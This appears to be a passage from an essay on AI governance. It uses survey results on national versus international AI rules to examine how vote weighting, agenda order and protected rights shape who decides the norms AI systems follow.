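International rules win easily if each country has one vote. They also win if votes are weighted by population, but only because of India. If Indian respondents had leaned towards national rules, those would have won by 79% to 12%. If votes are weighted by computing power, national rules win with China's votes alone, and three quarters of the votes go unused.

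The last result also shows why it matters who votes. If the American government voted instead of the American public, it would presumably choose national rules, which would then win by at least 75% to 25%, even if China switched sides.

One vote per country protects small states from large ones, but it makes one South African count for as much as 22 Indians. Counting by population treats people equally, except that it counts Chinese respondents who wanted international rules on the other side. Hardly anyone would call computing power a fair basis for a vote, but it does indicate whether a rule could work, since a rule that the United States and China ignored would not cover most of the powerful models.

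Having each country vote as a block also exaggerates the disagreement, because a large majority of countries can result from a small preference among their people. The average preference for international rules was about 3 percentage points with every country weighted equally, 1 point with countries weighted by population, and roughly zero with countries weighted by computing power.

### What has to be settled before anyone votes

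Even a fair procedure would not let people avoid arguing about whose norms are right, because a procedure needs some norms before it can start.

Somebody has to set the agenda, and the choice of questions and their order can affect the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about national and international rules, so respondents could not say that some uses of AI should have no rules. Respondents judged three subjects in random order, and their preference for international rules was nearly 3 points stronger for whichever subject came third than for the one that came first, a difference about as large as the average preference itself. Researchers can randomise the order across respondents, but an assembly has to discuss its subjects in a single order.

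The weights can't come from a vote either. If countries voted on whether to count by country or by population, they would first have to decide how to count that vote, and small countries would prefer to count by country.

Voting itself depends on some of the rights that no majority may override, which is a good argument for protecting them. If an assembly banned leaflets against heads of government, opponents of the ban could not campaign to reverse it, and later votes would mean less. This argument protects political speech, and probably the right to organise. It does little for a gay user whose neighbours want a chatbot to condemn his relationship, because an assembly could grant their wish and still hold honest votes. Protecting him requires a moral argument that he has a claim against the majority, and the majority may not accept it.

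Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting communities adapt AI systems for themselves, which would limit the damage from any one bad decision. But if the gay user and his religious community wanted different things from the chatbot, somebody would still have to decide which of them controlled the settings.

Organisers can make all these choices in public, record who objected and let people reopen them later, as Mushkani recommends. A country that lost the argument over weights would then at least know who was responsible and when it could try again. But a majority might want to abolish the right to reopen decisions, so someone has to protect that right from repeal before the first vote.
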